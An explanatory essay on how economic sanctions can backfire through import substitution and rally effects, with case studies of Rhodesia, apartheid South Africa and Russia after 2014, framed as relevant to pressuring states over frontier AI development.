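# Import substitution and rally effects under economic sanctions, and what they imply for coercion over frontier AI

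## How sanctions are meant to work, and two ways they can backfire

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that one state or a coalition (the sender) imposes on another state (the target) to change its behaviour or limit what it can do. They date back to at least 432 BC, when Athens shut the people of Megara out of its markets. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) traces the idea that sanctions could replace war to the US president Woodrow Wilson, who in 1919 recommended the boycott as a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy". In 1935 the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Abyssinia, but Italy did not withdraw.

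Sanctions can fail because they are too weak. They can also leave the sender worse off than if it had done nothing, because firms in the target country learn to make what the sender withholds, or because the public rallies behind the leaders the sender wanted to weaken. How often this happens, and under what conditions, matters for any plan to pressure a state into stopping or limiting frontier AI development, meaning the training of AI models at least as capable as any yet built.

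### From economic loss to concession

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) describes a direct and an indirect way that sanctions are meant to work. In the direct way, the target's government concedes because its losses from sanctions outweigh what it has at stake in the dispute. In the indirect way, sanctions reduce trade and incomes, which causes discontent among the public or an elite whose support the leader needs. The discontented then press the leader to concede, or overthrow the government and install one that will.

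The first step, economic harm to the target, usually happens. *Economics of Trade Sanctions* (2025), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes research finding that effects on targets are "negative, large, often long-lasting", while effects on senders tend to be small and brief.

Sanctions can also fail at later steps. A government can decide who bears the loss, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk note in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that authoritarian rulers often shift it onto their opponents and reward their supporters. Discontented people in such states also have few ways to pressure their rulers. And a leader may value the disputed policy more than the lost income. According to Pape, sanctions cut Iraq's national product by 48% for over five years in the 1990s, yet Iraq did not yield.

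Researchers disagree about whether greater economic losses bring more concessions, so economic loss is at best a rough guide to political results. Leaving out Iraq as an extreme case, Hufbauer and colleagues put the average cost to the target at 3.3% of national product where sanctions succeeded and 1.6% where they failed. Pape used an earlier edition of the same database but a much stricter definition of success, and found no statistically significant relationship.

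### Changing behaviour, limiting capability, sending a signal

The aim discussed so far is to change what the target does. Biersteker and van Bergeijk distinguish this from constraining the target, by making a forbidden activity more expensive or harder to supply, and from signalling to the target or to onlookers that the target has broken a norm. They report that a research consortium judged United Nations targeted sanctions effective 10% of the time at coercing a change in behaviour and 27% of the time at constraining or signalling. Part of that gap is probably because the latter aims are easier to achieve, since a sender can constrain a target without the target agreeing to anything.

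A measure can achieve the second aim without achieving the first. Pape's example is the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War, which helped defeat the German army by weakening the economy but never produced the popular pressure for surrender that the Allies also hoped for.

The distinction matters most for export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods or technology. They are usually meant to limit capability. Pape excludes strategic embargoes from his definition of sanctions because the sender does not offer to lift them in return for a concession. Hufbauer and colleagues also leave most national-security export controls out of their case list, although they include the Cold War embargoes on the Soviet bloc and China. The best-known success rates therefore provide little evidence about such controls.

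Signalling helps to explain why governments keep using a tool that so often fails to coerce. Whang (2011), in *Playing to the Home Crowd?*, writes the value of sanctions to the sender's leader as

U = P × B − (1 − P) × C + A − K

where P is the probability that the target concedes, B the benefit if it does, C the cost of losing the dispute, K the cost of imposing the measure and A the approval that the leader gains at home or abroad by acting. If P is zero, sanctions still pay as long as A is at least as large as C and K together. Whang then tested whether A exists in the United States and found that imposing sanctions does raise a president's approval rating. A leader may thus knowingly impose sanctions that have little chance of changing the target's policy.

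### Import substitution

Hufbauer and colleagues include two ways sanctions can backfire among their reasons sanctions fail. Pressure may unite a country behind its government, and it may lead the country to look for commercial alternatives.

Import substitution is the replacement of imported goods with domestic production. When the sender cuts off a good, it becomes scarce and its price in the target country rises, so local firms that could not compete with the foreign product can now sell at a profit. The higher price alone may not persuade them to build a factory, since the sender could lift the sanctions next year and let the cheaper import back in. But once buyers and officials expect the sender to cut them off again, a domestic source has value as insurance even if it costs more, and the state has a reason to subsidise it. Hufbauer and colleagues record that during the grain embargo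 and the gas-pipeline sanctions against the Soviet Union, American exporters feared a lasting reputation as "unreliable suppliers" as much as the lost sales.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe that states which expect sanctions stockpile, set up substitute production and shift their trade elsewhere before any are imposed, and that a sender with a record of harsh measures gives future targets a reason not to depend on it. Something similar may be happening in finance. The Italian research institute IAI links heavy American use of financial sanctions to a slow retreat from the dollar.

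Imports from other countries can look much like import substitution in the statistics. Suppose a country uses 100 machine tools a year, of which 60 come from the sender, 20 from other countries and 20 from its own factories. The sender then bans machine tool exports to that country.

| | From the sender | From other countries | Made at home | Total | Home share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
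| Supplier substitution | 0 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 22% |
| Import substitution | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 71% |
| No substitution | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

With supplier substitution, the country buys 50 more machines from other foreign suppliers and makes no more than before. It still depends on imports, and the sender could regain its leverage by bringing the new suppliers into the coalition. With import substitution, domestic output rises by 30, and that capacity may outlast the sanctions. In the last row, the home share rises from 20% to 50% only because imports have fallen, so a higher home share in official figures doesn't necessarily mean the country is making more machines.

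Sanctioned countries can switch suppliers on a large scale. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues) finds that the costs of Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey have fallen, perhaps by enough to offset the effects of Western sanctions.

### The rally effect

The indirect route to concession assumes that people who lose income blame their own government. They may blame the sender instead. A rally effect is a rise in support for the target's leaders caused by outside pressure, and leaders have often tried to bring one about. Mussolini promised to answer the League's sanctions with Italian discipline, sobriety and "our spirit of sacrifice". Hufbauer and colleagues think that a nationalist reaction blunted those sanctions, as well as Soviet pressure on Yugoslavia after 1948 and American pressure on Nicaragua in the 1980s.

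Biersteker and van Bergeijk expect a rally effect mainly where the population already approves of what the sender wants stopped, and where the government controls enough of the media to present the sanctions as an attack on the whole nation. Pape goes further, arguing that even in weak and divided states, outside pressure is more likely to strengthen rulers than to undermine them. The scholarly findings are more mixed. Whang contrasts Johan Galtung's study of Rhodesia in the 1960s, which found that sanctions united the target country, with later statistical work by Nikolay Marinov, which found that they destabilise leaders.

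### What counts as backfire

Sanctions backfire when they leave the target further from what the sender wanted than it would have been without them. This is a stronger claim than saying that sanctions failed, which means only that the target carried on as before. It also relies on a comparison with an outcome that nobody observes. Neither import substitution nor a rally effect amounts to backfire by itself, because a country can build expensive substitutes and still concede, or rally behind its president and still lose the capability that the sender was targeting.

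Comparing home production before and after a ban cannot establish the ban's effect. Suppose home production of machine tools rises from 20 to 50 in the five years after a ban. If the industry was already expanding and would have reached 45 anyway, the ban added 5. If it would have reached 60 with the help of imported components, the ban reduced output by 10, even though output more than doubled. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out that growth rates can also mislead, because an economy adjusting to sanctions can grow again while still producing less than it did before them, and the public may conclude that the worst is over.

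Changes in approval ratings are also hard to attribute to sanctions, because governments usually impose sanctions in response to something the target's leader has just done, and that act may itself be popular. Researchers have three main ways to work around these problems.

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. If output rises by 30% in industries that lost their imports and by 20% in industries that did not, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace. It can also exaggerate the gain to the whole country, for instance if the state helped the first group by moving money and engineers out of the second.

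In a **survey experiment**, researchers give randomly chosen respondents different information and compare their answers. In *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally Around the Flag?*, Frye (2017) asked 1,600 Russians in January 2017 to rate their support for the country's leadership from 1 to 5. The average was 3.59 among people given no reminder and 3.71 among those first reminded of American sanctions, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the reminder also gave the annexation of Crimea as the reason for the sanctions, the average rose to 3.95, so Crimea was producing the rally. But Russians had already lived with sanctions for over two years, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder and could not isolate the effect of the original news in 2014, which was already present in every group.

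People in authoritarian states may also hide their views. A **list experiment** lets them answer without exposing themselves. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.5, about 70% agree with the sensitive statement. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so small shifts in support are hard to detect.

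### How often sanctions succeed

The most cited success rate for sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who in 1990 counted successes in 40 of 115 cases since 1914, about a third. The rate was almost the same in the 2007 edition of their study, at 70 of 204 episodes (34%). Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30% of the time when the aim was to change a regime or a major policy.

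Hufbauer and colleagues score both the policy result and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4, multiply the two scores, and count a case as a "success" if the product is 9 or more. Sanctions that made a modest contribution to a goal the sender partly achieved therefore qualify.

Pape re-examined the 40 claimed successes in the 1990 edition using a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them had to come first, and no other explanation could be more credible. Only five cases passed. Of the other 35, he found that 18 were decided by force, 8 ended without a meaningful concession, 6 were trade disputes and 3 were indeterminate. For example, the database lists the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 as a success for American economic pressure, but Pape attributes it to a Soviet nuclear threat. Three of the five cases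 that passed concerned trivial matters. A more important one was South Korea's decision to give up a planned nuclear reprocessing plant under American and Canadian pressure, though he thought the causes were unclear even there.

Elliott replied, in the exchange that *International Security* published as *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, that the database was built to show whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it alone. That is a fair answer, but Pape's main point still holds. A government that plans to rely on economic pressure without force behind it should give more weight to 5 in 115 than to one in three. Both counts have a serious gap for the study of backfire, because the lowest score for the contribution of sanctions in the 1990 database covers "zero or negative contribution". Cases where sanctions did nothing are therefore grouped with cases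 where they made matters worse, and both are counted as failures.

### Threats that never become sanctions

Both counts also rest largely on sanctions that senders went on to impose. Suppose two targets would each lose 10 from sanctions, and one values the disputed policy at 6 and the other at 15. The first gives way once it believes the threat. The second holds out, so the sender has to impose sanctions. A study of imposed sanctions alone would find a success rate of zero, although half the threats worked. Because of this selection effect, Drezner (2003) infers in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should end before any sanction takes effect.

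A larger database lets researchers test Drezner's prediction that a large majority of successes come at the threat stage. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. If negotiated settlements count as successes, there were 576 successes, of which 262 (45%) came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions were imposed. That share is smaller than Drezner's argument predicts, but a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss all 262. Threats that went no further succeeded 46% of the time, and imposed sanctions 37%. Nearly half of the cases are trade disputes, where conceding usually means giving up less than it does in disputes over weapons or territory, so these rates may not carry over to security matters. The database also leaves out states that complied before anyone threatened them.

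The same sorting affects the evidence on backfire. Targets that hold out are likely to be those that can get substitutes or whose public backs the disputed policy. The histories of imposed sanctions therefore probably contain more import substitution and more rallying than a sender should expect from coercion in general. But a threat also gives a target that does not intend to comply time to stockpile and start building substitutes.

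## Rhodesia and South Africa under embargo

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony in which about 220,000 white people governed a far larger African population. On 11 November 1965 its prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence because Britain would not grant it under white minority rule. Britain imposed sanctions rather than send troops. Rhodesia became a standard example of both import substitution and a rally effect, but its white rulers gave way in 1979.

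On the day of the declaration, the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, froze Rhodesian assets in Britain, stopped arms sales and new investment, and banned purchases of Rhodesian tobacco (Mlambo, 2005, *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia*). The United Nations Security Council first recommended that all states break off economic relations with Rhodesia. In December 1966 it imposed a binding ban on selected goods, including oil, and in May 1968 it extended the ban to all imports and exports. London expected hardship to make white voters accept a move toward majority rule, according to the CIA intelligence memorandum *The Republic of Rhodesia*. In January 1966, Wilson promised Commonwealth leaders that sanctions would end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months" (Cervenka, 1971).

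Wilson had some grounds for confidence. Exports were worth about 40% of Rhodesia's national income, tobacco made up almost a third of them, and Britain supplied 30% of imports. But Britain had threatened sanctions as early as October 1964, and the Rhodesians used the next 13 months to sell the tobacco crop, stockpile petrol and vehicles, and move more than half of their foreign reserves out of London and Switzerland. After the declaration they also defaulted on more than £160 million of loans that the British government had guaranteed.

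### Galtung's argument

The classic account of why Wilson's plan might fail is *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions*, by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung (1967). Galtung called the idea that economic loss leads indirectly to concessions the "naive theory" of sanctions. He thought it ignored how people adapt. They find they can live with less, and shared sacrifice may bring them together. Loss can therefore unite a society at first and divide it only much later, if at all.

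He expected hardship to have this uniting effect under three conditions:

- People see the sanctions as an attack on the whole group, and not just on part of it.
- They feel little attachment to the sender, or actively dislike it.
- They believe in their own goals and see no better alternative.

White Rhodesians fitted the first and third conditions better than the second, since more than a quarter of them came from Britain. Smith's government responded by distinguishing the Crown from the British cabinet. It professed loyalty to the monarch in its proclamation of independence, which ended with "God Save the Queen".

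Galtung also noticed several ways hardship could turn into support. Shops in the capital, Salisbury, displayed posters of determined Rhodesians in uniform tightening their belts. Farmers gained standing because they would feed the country in a crisis, while the bankers, lawyers and journalists who made up much of the white opposition lost standing. Opponents of the government had no good way to find out how many others agreed with them, so they had little reason to act.

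Galtung's evidence for this claim about public opinion was thin. He relied mainly on his own observations and on informal interviews in January 1966, mostly with Rhodesian businessmen and with politicians from other African countries. He had no survey and no measure of opinion from before the sanctions. Observers put the white opposition at about 20,000, but he knew of no solid data behind that number. Any rally was confined to the white minority.

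Election results show that sanctions failed to break white political unity, but not that they created it. In May 1965, six months before sanctions began, Smith's party won all 50 of the seats that white voters controlled. It won all 50 again in 1970, 1974 and 1977, but it had no room to gain seats.

Galtung later described the same effect in Serbia under Slobodan Milošević, where even the democratic opposition thought the UN sanctions unjust. In *Economic sanctions*, Galtung (2006) argued that the sanctions had unified the population and so prolonged the war. He again relied on his own observations and conversations. The political scientist Gerald Schneider has since compared the effectiveness of sanctions from 1949 to 2023, and suggests that Galtung's pessimism partly reflected how rarely sanctions succeeded during the Cold War.

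### What happened to Rhodesian industry

In the first years of sanctions, petrol rationing and a shortage of spare parts cut car sales so much that Rhodesia's two car assembly plants closed. Tobacco production fell from 110 million kilograms in the 1965/66 season to 60 million in 1969/70. Figures that Mlambo collects from several authors show that the economy then recovered strongly before declining.

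| Period | Change in output or trade |
|---|---|
| 1965–68 | Exports fell by almost half |
| 1967–74 | The whole economy grew by about 8% a year |
| 1965–75 | Manufacturing output rose by 88%, or about 6.5% a year |
| 1975–78 | The whole economy shrank by over 12%, and income per head fell by 20% |

The range of manufactured products also grew, from 602 in 1963 to 3,837 in 1970. The government helped by licensing imports only of goods local firms could not make. Exchange controls stopped companies from sending profits abroad, and the money market lent those profits to manufacturers who could quickly start making the goods under sanctions. Many did not need a new factory, because about a quarter of Rhodesia's industrial capacity stood idle in 1965. Firms had built it for a federation with what are now Zambia and Malawi, and the federation had broken up in 1963.

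It is less clear how much of this growth the sanctions caused. The economist Roger Riddell attributed 61% of manufacturing growth between 1964 and 1978 to rising demand inside Rhodesia and only 30% to import substitution. He thought the main wave of import substitution had come before independence. The two causes are hard to separate, since the capital trapped by exchange controls probably also raised domestic demand. Still, his figures are a good reason not to attribute the whole 88% to sanctions.

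Rhodesian industry also depended on outside help. The country had no oil, and it needed export earnings to pay for machinery. South Africa and Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique, refused to apply the sanctions. By February 1966 vehicles were already bringing in about 150,000 litres of petrol a day from South Africa and Mozambique, half of Rhodesia's normal consumption. The Royal Navy patrolled the approach to the Mozambican port of Beira, so tankers used Lourenço Marques, further south. Rhodesian exports were labelled as South African or Mozambican.

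Other countries that officially supported the sanctions broke them too. Japanese, West German and French goods replaced British ones in Rhodesian shops, and from 1972 an American law allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome. Rhodesia's import substitution was thus combined with a great deal of supplier substitution and would hardly have been possible without it.

### Why growth stopped

*Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) offers a general explanation for why a target can cope well for years and then weaken. At first it can run down stocks, use spare capacity and cut inessential consumption, so the sanctions seem to have little effect. But each round of adaptation uses up some of those reserves and makes the next more expensive.

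By the mid-1970s Rhodesia's manufacturers had already replaced the imports that were easiest to make locally, and their machines were wearing out. Replacing the machines took foreign currency, which was running short. World oil prices had jumped in 1973, and Rhodesia paid more than the world price because every middleman who helped smuggle the oil took a share. The recession that followed lowered the prices of Rhodesia's exports. According to The Sunday News, a Zimbabwean newspaper, the country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) were 40% worse in 1979 than when sanctions began. To keep buying oil, the government cut other imports, including the spare parts that factories needed.

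The oil shock and the recession would have hurt Rhodesia even without sanctions, which makes their cost hard to estimate. Eddie Cross, chief economist of the Rhodesian Agricultural Marketing Authority, calculated that income per head in 1979 would have been 42% higher without the sanctions. Hufbauer and Schott put the cost at only $130 million a year. Cross's figure should carry little weight because it depends on guessing how an economy at war would have grown without sanctions. But a low annual average can also mislead, because it doesn't show how much harder the sanctions became to bear toward the end.

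### The settlement of 1979

Two African nationalist movements had been fighting the government since the 1960s, with little success until late 1972. Mozambique's independence in 1975 opened Rhodesia's long eastern border to them. Between 1975 and 1978, defence-related spending rose from 25% to 40% of the budget. White men aged 18 to 38 had to spend up to half the year on military duty. Net white migration went from a gain of 1,925 people in 1975 to a loss of 13,709 in 1978. By 1979 martial law covered over 90% of the country, and an army briefing described the position as "a sure-lose situation".

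South Africa reduced its oil deliveries to Rhodesia after Arab states stopped selling oil to South Africa, and Smith's government had to bring back petrol rationing in 1974. Later South Africa restricted trade to push Smith into negotiating with African leaders. Mlambo thinks this pressure was decisive in the end. Rhodesia had replaced British suppliers with South African ones, which gave South Africa the leverage that Britain had lost.

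Smith accepted talks at Lancaster House in London in 1979, and Zimbabwe became independent under majority rule the next year. In his memoirs, he says he changed his mind because the guerrillas were winning support among Africans and Western governments would not recognise his state. He does not give economic hardship as a reason, though a politician's memoirs are not a neutral source. The war was probably the main cause. Sanctions made the war harder for Rhodesia to fight, since it was short of foreign currency for weapons and had too few helicopters.

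Mlambo also calls sanctions a significant factor but not the most important one. He disagrees with the political scientist Harry Strack, who concluded in 1978 that sanctions had made white Rhodesians more determined to resist. Strack's view fits the first decade of sanctions better than the last few years. In *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688*, Broadberry and Harrison (2026) conclude from three centuries of cases that economic measures need both time and the backing of force to work. In Rhodesia, the guerrillas, not Britain, supplied that force.

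### South African arms and oil

South Africa was richer than Rhodesia, and the sanctions against apartheid, its system of racial rule, came more gradually. The UN called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963 and made it binding in 1977. In 1968 South Africa set up a state arms company, later called Armscor. By the 1980s the country was producing artillery, armoured vehicles and missiles, and exporting some of them. Its G5 howitzer had an unusually long range, although the design owed much to foreign engineers. Armscor also built six nuclear weapons, which the government dismantled around 1990.

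Advanced aircraft were harder to make. Armscor could modernise old French Mirage fighters with Israeli help, but it could not produce a new fighter. In Angola in 1987 and 1988, South African pilots faced newer Soviet-built aircraft and lost the control of the air they had held earlier in the war. The embargo helped create a substantial arms industry while denying the country some of the most advanced equipment.

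Oil was another weak point. Arab producers stopped selling to South Africa in 1973, and Iran, by then its main supplier, did so after the 1979 revolution. South Africa had almost no oil but a great deal of coal. Sasol, a state company founded in 1950, made liquid fuel from coal, as Germany had in the 1930s. It used steam and oxygen to turn the coal into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then passed the gases over a catalyst to produce the fuel. In the early 1960s Sasol met about 10% of the country's needs, according to a trade journal that Galtung cites. After 1973 the government ordered two much larger plants at Secunda, east of Johannesburg.

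Sasol existed long before the oil embargo, and high oil prices alone would have encouraged the government to expand it. The embargo added the fear that no oil would be available at any price. Even with the new plants, South Africa had to buy much of its oil through secretive middlemen. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that between 1973 and 1984 the country had paid 22 billion rand more for oil than it normally would have. Fuel from coal was expensive too, and when the world oil price collapsed in 1986, Sasol could not match the price of imports without state support. But once the country had paid for the plants, it had a strong reason to keep them running, and Secunda still makes fuel from coal decades after the embargo ended.

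Gardner and Mariotti (2026) compare the two countries in *From Condemnation to Action?* and find that both governments could shift much of the burden of sanctions from white residents to African workers, who could not vote either government out. Some white investors profited by buying factories cheaply from departing foreign firms or by joining state projects to replace imports. The economic controls that both governments introduced to cope with sanctions remained after minority rule ended.

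### The debt crisis and white voters

South Africa found no substitute for foreign credit. In July 1985, after months of unrest in black townships, the government declared a state of emergency. The American bank Chase Manhattan then refused to renew its short-term loans to South Africa, and other banks followed. In August President Botha gave a speech that disappointed hopes of reform, and the rand fell sharply. On 1 September the government froze repayments on about $14 billion of its roughly $24 billion in foreign debt.

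The banks left mostly to protect their money and reputations. No government had ordered them to leave, and the main American and European trade sanctions came only in 1986. But their departure had an effect similar to a financial embargo. A country that cannot borrow has to export more than it imports to repay its debts, which leaves less for investment. No local industry could replace foreign lenders the way Sasol could replace some imported oil.

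The best evidence for a rally effect among white South Africans is the election of May 1987, about seven months after the new sanctions. The governing National Party won 123 of the 166 seats. The Conservative Party, which thought the government was conceding too much, overtook the liberals to become the official opposition. But the township uprising had also frightened white voters, and the election result does not show how much they were voting out of that fear and how much out of resentment of sanctions.

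The 1987 result did not last. At the next election in 1989, the National Party lost seats to both the Conservatives and the liberals. The new president, F. W. de Klerk, legalised the African National Congress in February 1990 and released its leader, Nelson Mandela, from prison. In March 1992 de Klerk asked white voters whether negotiations should continue, and his campaign warned that a "no" would bring back isolation. About 69% voted "yes". The vote shows that a hard-line result under sanctions need not commit the public to holding out for good. It does not prove that sanctions had persuaded voters, because they were answering a different question from the one in 1987 and South Africa's situation had changed.

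### How much sanctions contributed to the end of apartheid

In *Sanctions on South Africa*, Levy (1999) concludes that the mid-1980s sanctions probably played a very small part in ending apartheid, and that their main effect was psychological. He cites their limited economic impact and the years between the sanctions and the political change. Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa* presents the economist Thomas Hazlett's argument that the collapse of communism mattered more, because it removed the threat of a radical left-wing government. Hazlett also notes that growth sped up after the 1986 sanctions, and that South African businesses gained $5–10 billion by buying the assets of departing Western firms at low prices.

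Mandela disagreed. When *Time* magazine asked him in 1993 whether sanctions had helped to end apartheid, he replied that there was "no doubt", according to WHYY's *Mandela's South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*. He had long campaigned for sanctions, so he was not neutral, but he had also spent years negotiating with the government they targeted.

The sceptics are probably right that the trade sanctions of 1986 did limited damage. However, growth after a slump is weak evidence that sanctions were harmless, and Hazlett's figures on trade don't measure the loss of foreign credit in 1985. That loss made apartheid harder to maintain. Black resistance was doing the same, and the end of the Cold War was making reform look less dangerous to white leaders. No one has found a convincing way to separate these causes.

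A target can succeed at import substitution and still concede, as Rhodesia and South Africa both did. In the early 1970s, many observers concluded that sanctions on Rhodesia had failed because its economy was booming and its government seemed secure. Rhodesia could replace many imports, but these observers wrongly assumed that it could keep bearing the burden of doing so. Sanctions may still have backfired for a time if they made white voters more stubborn and delayed a settlement.

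The delay matters most when the sender wants to stop a target from acquiring a capability. South Africa eventually gave up both apartheid and its nuclear weapons, but it had built the weapons while under embargo.

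## Russian public support after the 2014 sanctions

The evidence for a rally effect in Rhodesia and South Africa came from observers' impressions and a few elections. The evidence from Russia in 2014 is much better, because independent pollsters worked there and the election commission published results for individual polling stations. *To Russia with Love?* (Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi 2024) cites Levada Center polls that put approval of President Vladimir Putin at 65% in February 2014 and 80% in April. Between those polls, Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine and Western countries imposed sanctions, and either event could have caused the rise.

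### Crimea and sanctions in the same weeks

Russian forces seized Crimea at the end of February 2014. The United States responded with sanctions on 6 March (Frye 2019, *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rallying Around the Flag in Russia*), and Russia formally annexed the peninsula later that month. Polls from February and April cannot show which of these events changed people's minds.

Putin's approval had already reached 80% three months before the sanctions that did most of the economic damage, so those sanctions could only have helped to keep it high. According to Gold and colleagues, the March measures were mostly travel bans and asset freezes on selected Russians and companies. The broader, more damaging sanctions followed the downing of a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine on 17 July, which killed 298 people. A group of 37 countries then cut major Russian banks off from much of their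 foreign borrowing and banned exports of arms, some oil equipment and goods with both civilian and military uses. Putin's approval stayed high for more than four years, then fell while the sanctions were still in force.

The surge was also narrow. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, Mikhail Alexseev and Henry Hale found that support for Putin had risen to almost one and a half times its May 2013 level. Russian nationalism, already strong before the crisis, had changed much less, and people had become more worried about economic and social problems.

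### What reminders of sanctions did

Timothy Frye, a political scientist at Columbia University, used survey experiments to try to separate the effect of sanctions from that of Crimea. His January 2017 survey, described earlier, repeated one he had run with 2,000 people in November 2016. The table shows the average support for Russia's leadership in each survey, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Reminder before the question | November 2016 | January 2017 |
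|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| American sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| European Union sanctions | 3.46 | not asked |
| American sanctions imposed over Crimea | not asked | 3.95 |

Respondents reminded of American sanctions expressed slightly lower support in the first survey and slightly higher support in the second, in January. Both differences could be due to chance, but the surveys could also have missed a modest rally. Frye reports a p-value of 0.24 for the January difference, which implies a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so the true effect could have been anything from slightly negative to an increase of 0.3 points.

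The averages also hide differences between groups. Frye found that people who already distrusted Putin, or whose finances had suffered in the previous year, expressed less support when the survey mentioned sanctions. Among a separate set of respondents, who were reminded how badly the economy had done since 2014, support fell sharply for both Putin's supporters and his critics. Russian state media had tried to blame sanctions for slow growth, but many people evidently still held their own government responsible.

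The reminder that mentioned Crimea raised support in most groups, including Putin's critics and people in financial difficulty. Crimea was probably the main cause of the rally, as Frye concludes, but the reminder also mentioned sanctions. Some respondents may have reacted to foreigners punishing Russia for something these respondents thought was right. In that case, the combination of Crimea and the sanctions raised support, and separating their effects would require a comparison with people who were reminded of Crimea alone.

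Sanctions did make Russians dislike the sender more. In November 2016, the average rating of the United States was 1.92 among people reminded of American sanctions and 2.10 among people given no reminder. The drop came from Putin's supporters, while his critics hardly changed their view. The effect may be easy to reverse. In January 2017, Frye told one group that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions, and that group rated the United States 0.31 points higher than people who were told nothing. Anger at the sender did not measurably increase support for the Russian leadership, although such anger is often taken as a sign of a rally effect.

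Frye suggests that sanctions produced no rally because they targeted particular firms and individuals and did little harm to the general public. If so, his results may not apply to a broad embargo that affects everyone.

Both his surveys also came more than two years after the first sanctions. Alexseev and Hale (2020), in *Crimea come what may*, avoided this problem by combining an experiment with surveys from before and after the sanctions began. They tested whether sanctions might help a leader by leading people to blame foreigners for their economic troubles or to unite behind him against an outside threat. They found no broad gain for Putin from either. Sanctions reduced his support somewhat, though very little compared with what he gained from Crimea.

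Better-off Russians were an exception. Being well off made a person more likely to oppose the government before the sanctions and more likely to support it afterwards. Alexseev and Hale call this a "backlash of the better-off". This is a problem for advocates of "smart" sanctions, which target the elite to spare ordinary people, because prosperous citizens are among those a sender most wants to turn against the government.

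### Votes in regions that lost trade

Gold and colleagues reached a different conclusion by studying votes. They asked whether Putin and his party, United Russia, gained more in the parts of Russia where sanctions did more damage to trade. This comparison should remove the effect of annexing Crimea, as long as the annexation was equally popular across the country.

To measure the damage, they needed to know how much each region would have exported without sanctions. Simply comparing its exports before and after 2014 would not do, since the oil price and the rouble both changed sharply in those years. They used a gravity model, a standard tool for predicting trade between two places from their size and how easily they can trade with each other. In simplified notation:

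exports = (S / A) × (D / B) × F

S is the region's total sales abroad and D is the foreign country's total demand for imports. A and B adjust for each side's other trading options, and F measures how easily the region and the country trade with each other. Sanctions work by lowering F between Russian regions and the countries that impose them.

Gold and colleagues estimated F from trade in 2012 and 2013. They then put those old values into the model for 2014 and 2015, while keeping the changes in world trade that had nothing to do with sanctions. Because a change in trade between two places affects everyone else's options, they recalculated the other terms repeatedly until the numbers settled. The result was an estimate of what each region would have exported in a world without sanctions. A region's exposure is then

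exposure = (modelled exports − actual exports) / modelled exports

If the model predicted that a region would export $1,000 million and it exported $970 million, its exposure is 0.03. The average exposure was 0.017, a shortfall of 1.7%. A few regions had negative exposure because they found new customers and exported more than predicted. The researchers relied mainly on exports because Russia's own ban on Western food had distorted imports.

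They calculated exposure for 75 regions and compared it with election results in about 2,200 districts within those regions. For each district, they measured the change in results between the last election before the sanctions and the first one after (2012 and 2018 for the presidency, 2011 and 2016 for parliament). They also adjusted for differences in population, workforce, industry and earlier voting.

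The regime's vote share rose more where exposure was higher, by about an extra 0.49 percentage points for each additional 0.01 of exposure. Its average share rose from 60.0% to 66.3%, or by 6.3 points. Multiplying the average exposure by the estimated effect gives 0.8 points, so even if the estimate is correct, sanctions account for only about 13% of that rise. In their abstract, Gold and colleagues describe this as a 13% increase in the regime's vote share for the average district, but a 13% increase on 60% would be nearly 8 points, more than the whole rise.

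The regime's gains came mostly from the Communists, whose vote share fell by about 0.6 points in a district of average exposure. Liberal parties neither gained nor lost, and turnout did not change significantly. Gold and colleagues point out that the Russian Communist Party campaigns more on the lost power of the Soviet Union than on Marxism. Its voters may have moved to Putin once the West seemed to be attacking Russia. This is plausible, but election results cannot show why people switched.

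### Could fraud or Crimea explain the votes?

Official Russian results contain clear signs of fraud. Too many polling stations report round figures for turnout and vote shares, such as 50% or 75%. Fraud would create a false effect only if it had grown more in the regions that lost more trade. Gold and colleagues counted the suspicious figures in each district and found no such relationship. They also compared official results with how people said they voted in the European Social Survey, and the two matched fairly well across four large areas of Russia. The round-number test cannot detect other kinds of manipulation, such as employers pressing their staff to vote for the president.

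The apparent effect of sanctions is unlikely to be a simple recovery from an earlier fall in the regime's vote, which dropped from 70.4% in 2007–08 to 60.0% in 2011–12. A recovery would look like an effect of sanctions if the vote had dropped most in the regions that later lost the most trade, but Gold and colleagues found no relationship between exposure and the change in votes before 2014.

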